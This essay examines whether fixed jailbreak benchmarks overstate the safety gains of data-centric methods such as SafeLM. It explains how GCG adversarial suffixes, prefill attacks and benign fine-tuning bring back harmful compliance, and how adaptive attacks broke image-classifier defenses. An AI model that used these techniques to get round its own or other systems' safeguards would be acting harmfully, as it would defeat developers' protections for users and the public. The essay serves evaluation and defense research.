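# Do Static Jailbreak Benchmarks Overstate the Robustness of Data-Centric Safety Methods?

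## What a jailbreak benchmark measures and how training data is used for safety

A jailbreak benchmark is a list of harmful requests and a way of scoring the replies, used to measure how often a large language model helps with things its developer wanted it to refuse. The result is usually a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Most methods for lowering the ASR correct a model after it has learned from the web. Data-centric safety methods instead change the text the model learns from, for example by removing or rewriting harmful documents. Their developers usually cite a lower ASR on a fixed set of prompts as evidence that they work, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the ASR is measured.

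### How a model learns to refuse

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This is the longest stage of training, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse any kind of request. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant using example conversations (instruction tuning) and human or automated ratings of its answers. Post-training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for help with things like malware and weapons.

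A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations for why jailbreaks exist. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two objectives. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an odd format or encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models at the time. The larger of their two prompt sets contained only requests that both models refused when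 asked directly.

### From a request to a percentage

To measure an attack success rate (ASR), researchers take a list of requests and apply an attack to each. The attack may add text, translate the request, embed it in a story or, for a direct request, leave it unchanged. The model then generates one or more responses, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides which count as successes. Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes can differ from model to model.

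AdvBench and HarmBench are two of the four benchmarks that recur in this literature. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its main list has about 500 harmful instructions, and an attack counts as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve images. It also standardized details that earlier work had left open, such as the maximum length of the model's reply. Changing that length could alter the attack success rate by up to 30% under the cruder scoring rules used at the time.

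Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so that a model which refuses everything does not pass for a good one. They also keep a public archive of jailbreak prompts. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a different complaint: a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker. Their StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 requests with checkable answers and grades each reply as

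score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A rambling reply without usable content scores zero, exactly as a refusal does. An average StrongREJECT score is therefore a measure of usefulness and cannot stand beside a HarmBench ASR as if both were shares of requests.

Any of these lists can be used for two different tests, because researchers can send each request unchanged or add a jailbreak to it first. Zou and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-4 with the same 388 requests and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model complied with. The rate was 8.0% for the direct requests and 34.5% when they added the most effective single string of optimized text. It was 46.9% when they tried several such strings and counted a request as a success if any of them worked.

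The name of a benchmark also doesn't show whether the prompts were fixed or adapted to the model being tested. HarmBench comes with results for 18 attack methods, some of which search for a new prompt against each model, but many researchers use only its list of requests. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested their models separately on the plain requests from four benchmarks and, as a harder test, on prompts optimized against each model.

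The measured success rate also depends on how many responses are sampled for each prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and compliance the next time. If each response has probability p of succeeding, the probability that at least one of K independent responses succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes K = 392 from one published attack. With that K and a p of 1%, the probability is 98%. The same team sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more varied, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for the same model with one response each, under a slightly different judge. Much of the success credited to an attack's design may therefore come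 from repeated sampling.

### Static and worst-case ASR

A static benchmark is a set of test prompts that researchers fixed before the defense existed and did not change in response to it. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designed or optimized against a particular defense, knowing how it works. The relation between the two is easiest to see in symbols. Let r stand for a request, a for an attack and n for the number of requests. Let S(r, a) equal 1 if the judge counts a success when the attacker uses a on r, and 0 otherwise. The ASR of one attack is then

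ASR(a) = (1/n) × Σ S(r, a), summed over all n requests.

For a whole set of attacks F, let S(r, F) equal 1 if at least one attack in F succeeds on r, so that

ASR(F) = (1/n) × Σ S(r, F).

Static ASR is ASR(F), where F is the benchmark's fixed set of attacks. Worst-case ASR is ASR(A), where A contains every attack that the threat model allows. A threat model specifies what attackers know, what they can change and what resources they can use. For instance, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gives the attacker ten attempts per request and measures the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds.

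Suppose that the fixed attacks are among those the attacker may use, so that F lies inside A. Every request that falls to something in F then also falls to something in A. It follows that S(r, F) ≤ S(r, A) for each request, and hence

ASR(F) ≤ ASR(A).

Static ASR cannot exceed worst-case ASR if the model, the requests and the judge stay the same. The condition on F is also needed, because a benchmark that includes attacks on the model's weights could well produce a higher ASR than the worst case for an attacker who can only type prompts.

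An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can lie even with three attacks and four requests.

| Invented example | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | success | refusal | refusal | refusal | 25% |
| Attack B | refusal | success | refusal | refusal | 25% |
| Attack C | refusal | refusal | success | refusal | 25% |
| Any of the three | success | success | success | refusal | 75% |

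Suppose three attacks each succeed on a different 25% of requests. A researcher who reports each attack separately, or only the best one, will report a success rate of 25%, but an attacker who can try all three will succeed on 75% of requests. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports both the success rate of the best single attack and the share of requests on which any attack succeeds.

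Nobody can compute ASR(A) for a real model, because A is too large to search exhaustively. An adaptive attack searches only part of A, so its success rate is a lower bound on ASR(A). Chao and colleagues make this point about prompts taken from attacks on undefended models, and it applies to stronger tests too. A weak adaptive attack may have a lower success rate than the fixed list, in which case the fixed list gives the better estimate.

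Some papers also count attempts where others count requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts. Fixed templates that disguise the request succeeded 0.04% of the time against Fable 5 and 0.17% against Opus 4.8, while an adaptive search that keeps refining its more promising prompts succeeded roughly 5% to 9% of the time across the three models in the study. The 0.17% rate represents 80 successes in about 50,000 attempts, but it does not show how many different requests those successes cover.

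### The level and the drop

The inequality concerns the ASR of one model. A developer who presents a new safety method usually claims that it reduced ASR from a high level in the undefended model to a low level in the defended one. The inequality holds for each model, but it does not determine what happens to the difference between their ASRs. The figures below are again invented.

| Invented case | Test | Undefended | Defended | Drop |
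|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain that vanishes | Static | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| Gain that vanishes | Adaptive | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Gain that the static test hides | Static | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Gain that the static test hides | Adaptive | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

When the gain vanishes, the defense removes four fifths of successful attacks on the static benchmark but barely lowers the success rate of an attacker who adapts. In the other case, the fixed prompts are too weak to work against either model, so both look safe, and the defended model's real advantage appears only under stronger attacks.

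A little algebra shows what separates the cases. Call the distance between a model's worst-case and static ASR its gap. Then

static drop − worst-case drop = gap of the defended model − gap of the undefended model.

With the adaptive figures standing in for the worst case, the vanishing gain gives 32 − 5 = 27 on the left and 82 − 55 = 27 on the right. A static benchmark therefore overstates the benefit of a defense exactly when adaptation helps the attacker more against the defended model than against the undefended one. This is quite likely if the defense blocks little besides the prompts in the benchmark, and less likely if it removes something that every attack needs. Each method therefore has to be tested to find out how large the gap is and whether the drop persists under adaptive attack. The comparison is fair only if the attacker puts the same effort into both models, which is easy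 to neglect when the first attempt on the undefended model succeeds.

### What the attacker can reach

The set A depends above all on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who can only send prompts uses a chat window or an API, reads the replies and revises the prompt. Some services also return the probabilities of possible tokens, which gives an automated search much more information. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) treats this as a separate level of access. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, covers only attacks through the prompt and leaves out attackers who can write part of the reply or retrain the model.

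Some providers offer those further powers without releasing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents a feature called prefill, which lets a customer write the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. A provider can withhold this feature, and models that do not support it return an error. Some providers also offer fine-tuning services, which train a private copy of the model on the customer's own examples. Sam and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning, for instance on school mathematics, can weaken refusals. Adversarial fine-tuning aims to restore harmful behavior or knowledge.

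An attacker with full access has the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. They can prefill replies, retrain the model and run it without the provider's filters. The relevant property in this case is tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard when the attacker can change the weights.

Two attacks at different levels of access will come up repeatedly. The gradient-based suffix attack of Zou and colleagues, known as GCG, looks for a string of text which, added to a harmful request, makes compliance likelier. It does not search for a harmful answer directly. It minimizes the quantity

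loss = −log P(affirmative opening | request + suffix),

which is small when the model is likely to begin by agreeing. At each step the algorithm uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the loss would respond to a change in each token, to draw up a shortlist of replacements. It then tests a random batch of these one-token changes on the model itself, keeps the best and starts again. Nasr and colleagues put the cost at 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries for a suffix of 20 tokens.

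GCG needs a model's weights to search for a suffix, but the finished suffix can be used without them. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it worked on 84% of 100 held-out requests. The suffixes that succeeded against GPT-4 came from searches on smaller open models. A suffix is therefore an optimized attack on the model it was computed for, but a static prompt when a benchmark later reuses it on other models. Nasr and colleagues add that running GCG unchanged against a new defense is still a weak test, because the algorithm doesn't account for how the defense works.

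A prefilling attack achieves a similar result with far less computation. Normally the model draws its first token from P(y₁ | x), where x is the request, and after a harmful request most of that probability is on the opening of a refusal. The attacker instead writes the first k tokens, a compliant opening, and the model continues from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₖ), under which a refusal is unlikely. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) attributes this kind of weakness to safety training that acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. GCG exploits the same weakness by finding a prompt that gets the model to write the compliant opening itself.

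Struppek and colleagues tested 23 prefilling strategies, with five variants of each, on 50 open-weight models. They also tried each request without prefilling, with the same 115 attempts, so that repetition alone could not explain the result. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any strategy worked. By this measure, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% for nearly all the large recent models they compared, and 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking.

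### Shaping behavior and withholding knowledge

Data-centric methods have two different aims. Some try to shape behavior, so the model still learns about dangerous subjects, but in a form that should teach it to handle them well. Sam and colleagues describe the main techniques. Another model can rewrite a harmful web page to keep the facts and explain why acting on them would be dangerous. Developers can turn the worst pages into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a reasoned refusal. They can also scatter a special tag through harmful passages, so that the model learns to associate the tag with such content. As the model writes, a modified search procedure then discards continuations that the tag would be likely to follow. This safeguard lies partly outside the model's weights, so an attacker who runs the model on their own machine can leave the search procedure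 out.

Safety pretraining puts safety data or labels into pretraining, before any instruction tuning. Its proponents argue that post-training changes the surface of a model's behavior but leaves what the model learned earlier in place. The best-known example is SafeLM, for which *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%.

Data filtering can serve the other aim, withholding knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to produce models that know little about the biology relevant to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version of the pipeline a trained classifier then selected which of these to remove. Their stricter filter used only the keywords and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A model trained on the remaining documents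 may be willing to answer a dangerous question but lack the knowledge to answer it accurately.

Developers also filter training data to improve a model's behavior rather than to withhold knowledge, for example by removing insults and threats. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well for this purpose. Technical knowledge, they argue, comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a propensity such as toxicity or readiness to comply with harmful requests needs no precise information and can emerge from almost any text. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile their own results with less favorable ones elsewhere.

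Methods that shape behavior and methods that withhold knowledge need different tests. A method that shapes behavior leaves the capability in the model, and the attacker has to get at it, so ASR under attack is a natural measure. ASR can mislead when a method withholds knowledge, because a judge that looks only for refusals will count a filtered model's wrong answer as a successful attack. It is more informative to test the knowledge itself, and to test it again after the attacker has tried to restore it. The attacker can do this through adversarial fine-tuning or, without access to the weights, by putting the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

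## The case for the reported gains from safety pretraining

The case for safety pretraining starts from the claim that post-training does not erase what a model learned earlier. As Maini and colleagues put it, "alignment is not unlearning". If they are right, developers who want safety to last should build it in during pretraining.

### Why post-training may be shallow

Several observations suggest that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse and leaves its harmful behavior in place. Attacks such as GCG can draw harmful text out of a safety-trained model, so the model must still be able to produce it. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to make a trained model forget chosen material, have found this very difficult. Further training on harmless data can also make a model comply with harmful requests again. Since that data doesn't teach harmful behavior, the model most likely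 had the behavior already.

Maini and colleagues call their version of this idea the Outer Onion Hypothesis. It holds that post-training can remove risks near the surface of a model's behavior, but that risks absorbed early in pretraining lie in the core and are much harder to remove. The researchers compare the remedy to a child's upbringing, in which adults introduce violence and injustice in a controlled setting and explain them. The analogy is weak evidence about neural networks, but the hypothesis is testable. Two models could be given different pretraining and the same safety training, then fine-tuned on harmless data. If the fine-tuning removes the outer layer, the model with the safer core should comply with fewer harmful requests.

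Even if late safety training is shallow, it does not follow that early safety training is deep. Attackers may also be able to bypass refusals learned in pretraining, and only experiments can settle whether they can.

### An early test with preference scores

The idea is older than SafeLM. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of using human preferences during pretraining and found that conditional training worked best. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to estimate P(text), while conditional training teaches it to estimate P(text | score), where the score reflects how well a passage fits human preferences. The model still learns from the whole corpus, including the bad parts, but it also learns which parts are bad, so a developer can have it generate text conditioned on a good score.

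Conditional training cut the rate of undesirable content by up to an order of magnitude, both without a prompt and with adversarially chosen prompts. On all three tasks tested, preference-based pretraining matched or beat the usual sequence of ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback, sometimes by a wide margin.

Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), also compares starting feedback early and late in pretraining. It reports the average misalignment score of models' responses to adversarial prompts found by red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave). Models that had feedback throughout pretraining always scored better than those that had it only for the last 330 million tokens, and tended to score better than those that had it for the last 1.6 billion. This is fairly direct support for starting early, and searching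 for bad prompts is a harder test than using a list written in advance. But an average can hide the few prompts that work best, and a misalignment score is not an ASR. The models were also tiny, at around 100 million parameters.

### How SafeLM is trained

SafeLM is larger, with 1.7 billion parameters, but still small for a language model. Maini and colleagues copied the architecture and training settings of SmolLM2, an open family of small models, and started with the same mixture of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The instruction-tuned model they released, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, was pretrained on 600 billion tokens.

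The team first scored the text for harm from 0 to 5. A 0 is fit for any audience, mild swearing is a 1, encouragement of self-harm is a 4, and hate speech or violent threats are a 5. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample to serve as the reference. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the corpus, and each document got the higher of their two scores. On held-out text, this pair caught 95% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more. A profanity checker that earlier developers had used to clean a well-known training set caught 3%. The team accepted many false positives because it mainly wanted to keep harmful text out of the safe subset.

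Another model, Llama 3.1-8B, rewrote the documents that scored 1 to 3. It received a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between friends, and instructions to make every sentence safe when read alone. In one example, it turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a parent's answers to a child's questions about the picture. Early instructions produced text so sanitized that it left out important details, and the team revised them repeatedly. The resulting synthetic dataset had about 100 billion tokens.

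The worst documents, those scored 4 or 5, became refusal dialogues, some of which also suggest a harmless alternative. Their topics include malware, fraud, harassment and disinformation, which jailbreak benchmarks also cover. Llama 3.1-8B then turned these dialogues into moral education texts, which explain the reasons for refusing in the style of ordinary educational web articles.

The last component is the harmfulness tag, which the team added only to harmful passages. The number of tags was 5% of the passage's length, which gave a lower ASR than 3% or 10%.

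SafeBeam, the search procedure that uses these tags while the model writes, is a variant of beam search. Ordinary beam search keeps k partial replies at a time, extends each with several likely next tokens and then keeps the k most probable results. SafeBeam adds a check before the final choice. For every candidate it computes

risk = P(tag | prompt + reply so far + candidate token).

It discards the half of the candidates with the highest risk, and only then picks the k most probable of those that remain.

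Suppose, hypothetically, that k = 1 and four candidates have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, with risks of 30%, 20%, 2% and 1%. Ordinary beam search would keep the first, while SafeBeam drops the two riskiest and keeps the third, which is the more probable of the remaining two. SafeBeam compares the candidates' risks only with each other and sets no fixed limit, so it would still keep one if all four were dangerous. It can steer a reply only when some of the likely continuations lead to safer text.

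### Results before and after fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) at three stages. First, they tested the base models with harmful requests that they had reworded as text to complete. They then instruction-tuned every model on data that included refusals, and tested it with plain requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and a set from a competition on detecting hidden triggers in models. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and repeated the test. They judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier, using slightly modified instructions.

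| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The team reports that the base model's attack success rate fell from 44% to 11%, a fourfold difference, but that comparison includes SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining lowered the rate by about a third.

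The best evidence that safety pretraining adds protection beyond ordinary post-training comes from fine-tuning the models further. After safety instruction tuning, all three variants had attack success rates close to zero, so the plain benchmark showed almost no benefit from safety pretraining. A few rounds of fine-tuning on arithmetic then raised the standard model's rate from 1.6% to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's rose to 23.0%. That gap of almost 16 points was not visible on the easier test, which in this case understated the benefit of the method.

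The claim by Maini and colleagues that their models showed "only a marginal increase" after fine-tuning is harder to accept. Increases from 0.7% to 23.0% and from zero to 8.3% aren't marginal. Fine-tuning returned the standard model to 88% of its base-model ASR, the safety-pretrained model to 80%, and the version with SafeBeam to 72%. These ratios are rough, because the base models faced reworded requests, but they suggest that fine-tuning removed most of the protection post-training had added to each model. The safety-pretrained models ended with lower ASR mainly because their base models had lower ASR. This reading is consistent with the onion hypothesis, which predicts a safer core under a fragile surface.

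The headline result is a fall in ASR from 38.8% with standard pretraining to 8.4% with safety pretraining and SafeBeam. It comes from the last row of the table, though the chart shows 8.3% instead of 8.4%. ASR here is how often a model complies with plain benchmark requests after being fine-tuned on harmless mathematics. Nobody optimized a prompt against either model. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Maini and colleagues give the same two percentages and attribute them to "standard LLM safety benchmarks".

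This makes the headline result a static ASR, though from a more demanding test than usual. The fine-tuning does stress the safeguards, and the team calls it an attack, but it is a weak one because the person doing it isn't trying to cause harm and doesn't choose the data or prompts with the defense in mind. Of the 30.5-point drop in the chart, 15.8 points remain with ordinary decoding, and the other 14.7 depend on using SafeBeam.

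### Which ingredients mattered

To find the source of the gain, Maini and colleagues trained models on successively richer versions of the data and measured the attack success rate against each one after fine-tuning it on GSM8K.

| Pretraining data | ASR after fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Safest documents only (score 0) | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
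| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral education texts added | 20.0% (text) or 23.0% (charts) | −5.1 or −2.1 |
| With tags and SafeBeam added | about 8% | −12 or −15 |

The text and the charts give different ASRs for the model with moral education data. The 23.0% shown in two charts is probably correct. On either figure, adding moral education data produced the smallest improvement in the table, although the team credits it with "the largest gain". The resulting model does have the lowest ASR of any model without the tags. The order of the additions may also matter. The moral education texts are rewritten versions of the refusal dialogues, so much of what they could teach may already have been in the data.

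The second row shows the most surprising result, that training on only the safest documents made the model more likely to comply. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. The result fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering does much less for a model's behavior than for its knowledge. It also distinguishes SafeLM from the simplest version of data-centric safety, in which developers only delete whatever looks harmful.

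The team also tested whether tags have to come early. After the GSM8K fine-tuning, a model that had standard pretraining and saw the tags only during instruction tuning had an ASR of about 30%, against about 8% for the model that had them in pretraining. The difference is large, but timing may not account for all of it, because the 8% matches the result for the full recipe, which also includes the rewritten and refusal data.

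### Why exposure to harmful text can help

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the poor result with only safe documents. The researchers also think that post-training bypasses toxic behavior without removing it. They conclude that if post-training can't eliminate a model's knowledge of toxicity, developers might do better to strengthen that knowledge, so that the model represents toxicity clearly enough to be detected and suppressed.

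The reasoning turns on how networks store concepts. A network tends to represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. It usually has to hold more concepts than that space has dimensions, so some directions overlap, and pushing on one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

entanglement(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j,

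where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it shares its line with another. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

They first tried this in a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, for which the limit is 0.43. They gave the network very little data on some features, then gradually supplied more. The entanglement of the rare features dropped sharply and approached the average for the rest. Toxicity would be a rare feature in a carefully cleaned corpus, so a developer who tried to suppress it might damage unrelated abilities.

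For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They held the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, in steps from 0% to 25%. They trained on each mixture twice. They then trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to recognize toxic text from the activations of each attention head. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan than with none, but the model with 4chan data had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

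Those heads matter for inference-time intervention, the method the team used to reduce toxicity. It shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model is writing. Without the intervention, models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic output. With it, models trained on some 4chan data were less toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but beyond a certain share, adding more 4chan data made the output more toxic again. Li and colleagues do not recommend a share as high as 25%, which they included to make sure their range covered the best value.

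How much this supports SafeLM is debatable. Li and colleagues and SafeLM's developers agree that deleting harmful text can leave a model worse at handling it, and Sam and colleagues also found that introducing safety data earlier made harmful and safe text easier to tell apart in a model's activations. But Li and colleagues measured toxic language, not compliance with harmful requests, and they added raw abuse, whereas SafeLM's developers mostly rewrote it. Their method also resembles SafeBeam in that pretraining gives the model a clearer internal signal of harm, but a separate procedure has to act on that signal during generation, because a model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it.

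Later work has questioned whether safe data is enough, even when it includes careful explanations. *Beyond Safe Data* argues that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into unsafe behavior, which no filter on individual documents would catch. Its method inserts short safety reflections into the pretraining text at regular intervals, so that the model learns to assess what it has just read or written. In experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, this substantially reduced the success of both prompt-based and fine-tuning attacks.

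### What the experiment controls for

The strongest point in SafeLM's favor is that its developers could run a controlled comparison. Commercial models differ in size, data, post-training and much else, so an outsider who finds one safer than another can rarely say why. Maini and colleagues kept the architecture and training settings fixed and varied the pretraining data. They also gave the standard model safety examples during instruction tuning, which made their own method look less impressive than it would have against a weaker baseline.

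The post-training was nearly identical. For models with harmfulness tags, the team also added tagged examples to the instruction-tuning data so that the models would keep using the tag correctly. The headline comparison also applies SafeBeam, a safeguard used during generation, to the safety-pretrained model but gives the standard model no such safeguard. A developer could add one, such as a separate classifier that screens each continuation. The drop from 38.8% to 23.0% is therefore the cleaner estimate of the effect of the pretraining data.

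The gain does not seem to have come from making the model less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with the rewritten, refusal and moral education data. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, although neither model could do much mathematics. The paper also reports that safety pretraining caused no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. However, its introduction mentions excessive refusals as a modest drawback, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

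Maini and colleagues have released their safety classifier, the refusal and moral education datasets, and the tests for base models. Model checkpoints are also public, including versions trained with different combinations of the ingredients, so other people can attack the models without paying for a pretraining run. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, used the checkpoints to examine which ingredients still produce refusals after an edit to the model's weights. Sam and colleagues, whose first two authors also worked on SafeLM, have since tested how the timing of such interventions affects robustness to GCG.

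## How adaptive attacks overturned image-classifier defenses

SafeLM's headline figure comes from prompts that nobody optimized against the model. Critics of such figures usually point to image classification, where for more than a decade researchers have proposed defenses and reported high robustness, only for other researchers to break them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed were ineffective. Nasr and colleagues see jailbreaks as another instance of the same problem and think adaptive testing of language-model defenses is in a worse state now than image research was ten years ago.

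### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would see little or no difference. Let x be the original image, y its correct label, δ the alteration and f the classifier. The attacker wants

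f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the attacker's budget, usually a limit on how much any single pixel value can change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every alteration within the budget. Unlike ASR, it is higher for more robust classifiers. Computing it exactly is infeasible for realistic networks, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that this gives an upper bound. A weak attack therefore makes robust accuracy look too high and ASR look too low.

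The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss L that is large when the classifier is wrong, and repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the loss:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))).

Here η is the step size, and P brings the image back within the budget if a step exceeds it. PGD takes little compute and works well on ordinary networks, but it needs a useful gradient. Many defenses turned out to do little more than make the gradient less useful to the attack.

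### Defensive distillation and the detectors

Defensive distillation, by Papernot and colleagues, was one of the first defenses to attract wide attention. It trains a network on the class probabilities that an earlier network assigned to the same images. This cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

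The older attacks had failed for a numerical reason, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, identified. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. Distillation makes the logits very large, so the correct class gets a probability p of almost exactly 1 and every other class gets almost 0. The gradient of the usual loss is

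∇L = −(1 − p)∇z + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes,

where z is the logit of the correct class and zᵢ and pᵢ are the logit and probability of a wrong one. Every term now has a factor close to zero, and the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner artificially shrank the logits, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the wrong label of their choice on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits.

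Other researchers tried to detect altered images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Attackers who knew how the detector worked could evade all ten. Against these attackers, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

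A detector by Grosse and colleagues shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial images and trains it on examples of them. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had computed for the unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the protected network, it succeeded every time, and the average alteration was only about 10% larger than on the unprotected network. The 98.5% detection rate is the image counterpart of a low ASR on a static benchmark, because the attacks were made for one model and reused on another.

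### Gradient masking in the ICLR 2018 defenses

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defense looks strong because it keeps the attacker's optimizer from finding attacks that would succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially.

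Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, was one of the six. It replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, which fills up like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In symbols, digit k of l is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise.

A small change in x usually leaves the digits unchanged, because a digit flips only when x crosses a mark. The slope of τ is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the marks, so PGD cannot work through the encoding. Buckman and colleagues knew this and wrote a special attack that searched over the encoded digits. With a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the attack reduced a network defended only by the encoding to 50% accuracy. They also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains the network on freshly attacked images and is a different method from adversarial fine-tuning.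 The combination kept 80% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding for computing the network's output. To compute the gradient, however, they replaced it with a ramp,

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which starts at the same mark but rises steadily. The ramp has a usable slope. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is good enough. With this change, the accuracy of the network that had only the encoding fell from 50% to 0%. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% at the same budget, so an apparent gain of 30 points was really a loss of about 20. Athalye and colleagues attribute the loss to training against the weaker attack, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

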